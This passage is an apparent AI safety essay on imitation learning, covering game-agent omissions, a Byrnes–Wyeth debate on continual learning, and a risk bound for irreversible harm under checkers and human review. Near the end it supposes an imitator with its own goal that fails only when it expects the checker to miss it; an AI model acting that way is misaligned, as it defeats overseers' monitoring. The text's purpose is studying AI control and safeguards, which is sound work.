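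The agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Five agents built all 37 parts of a shelter. The guide explained on the same page how to fit a door lock, which needed only two units of wood and one of stone. Three of the five fitted one, but the other two moved on as soon as the counter reached 37 out of 37. Twelve of the 14 agents also filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and many entered dungeons without full armour.

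This was a single run of a game, and the agents were not imitating people, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often an imitator would forget something important. But an AI imitating a researcher could make the same kind of error in a laboratory. If it mistypes a command, the computer reports an error, but if it forgets to make a backup, everything appears normal until someone needs the backup. Voting doesn't help if every copy forgets, and the imitator won't ask a human about a step it has forgotten. A written list of required steps would help, as long as someone other than the imitator wrote it.

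### Can an imitator learn on the job?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a pure imitator can learn enough to do long research. In a forum exchange with Cole Wyeth, whose safety plan relies on imitation, Byrnes argued that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person but not the way a person figures things out over weeks and months. Developers could add another learning method that keeps changing the system as it works, but the system would then be partly a product of that method, and the argument that imitators are safe would no longer apply to it. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player trained to copy people who are nice to the ghosts, which will soon stop being nice if it goes on learning from the game's score.

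Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, explains why imitation alone would not be enough. A network's weights are fixed after training, yet it would have to reproduce what a learner achieves by changing its own weights over millions of steps. Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with no linear algebra, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not build on them. A person who studied the books for weeks would change as they read, but the model would have to make sense of the unfamiliar text from scratch for each token it produced, using only a fixed number of layers.

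Commenters replied that a model can write notes for itself, and that the stored results of processing earlier text can serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Byrnes answered that the notes would be as unintelligible to the model as the textbooks. Another commenter thought the limit came from the transformer's design rather than from imitation, because a network with suitable recurrent memory could in principle learn for much longer. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

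Wyeth replied in the earlier exchange that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human would learn too. He proposed training only by imitation, with better algorithms that copy people over longer periods, including how they learn. The system might change its own weights as it worked, but only in the way that best imitated the person's learning, so imitation would remain the only objective.

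This is a good answer in principle, but it makes the guarantee much harder to obtain. The model class has to include how the researcher learns as well as what the researcher does at any one time, and the recordings have to be long enough to show the learning. If a project takes two years, or about 500 working days, 10,000 recorded days contain only 20 complete examples. For a class of a million policies and a 1% chance of failure, Foster and colleagues' bound on the squared Hellinger distance is then 1.84, which is useless because the maximum possible value is 2.

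Byrnes asked why one wouldn't run a million fast copies of such an imitation if it were possible. Wyeth answered partly that it might be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years. No human has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do.

### When long research would be safe despite a floor

Let $f$ be the probability that the imitator attempts an irreversibly harmful action at a given step, and $m$ the probability that every safeguard misses such an attempt. The risk over $H$ steps is then at most

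$$H f m.$$

Suppose $f$ is one in a million. For a sixty-day project of 1.2 million keystrokes, the risk stays below 1% only if $m$ is less than about one in 120. If the imitator and its checker share the misunderstanding behind 5% of the harmful attempts, the risk is about 6%, even if the checker catches all the others. So the checker has to be good at catching this particular imitator's errors. Testers can plant errors to measure that, but the errors they think of planting may not be the ones that the imitator and checker share.

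It is easier to reduce the number of steps that could do irreversible harm. Engineers can give the imitator copies of the data to work on, hold its emails for review and keep its programs away from laboratory equipment. If only 100 actions in the project could then do irreversible harm, a person could examine each one carefully. Even if the imitator got 1% of those wrong and the person missed 1% of the mistakes, the risk for the whole project would be about 1%. The safeguards would also have to cover harmful omissions, for example by making backups automatically. If the imitator learns as it works, someone would have to test it again after it changes, because the earlier tests were run on a different policy.

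These measures rely on the imitator not choosing when to fail. An imitator with its own goal could take harmful actions only when it expected the checker to miss them, and $m$ might then be close to 1.

The finished research also has to be safe to use. A sound checker can verify a proof, and a new chemical process can be tested first at a scale where failure does little harm. A design for a much more powerful AI system may allow neither safeguard, because nobody has a sound checker for whether such a system is safe, and the first real test could do irreversible harm.
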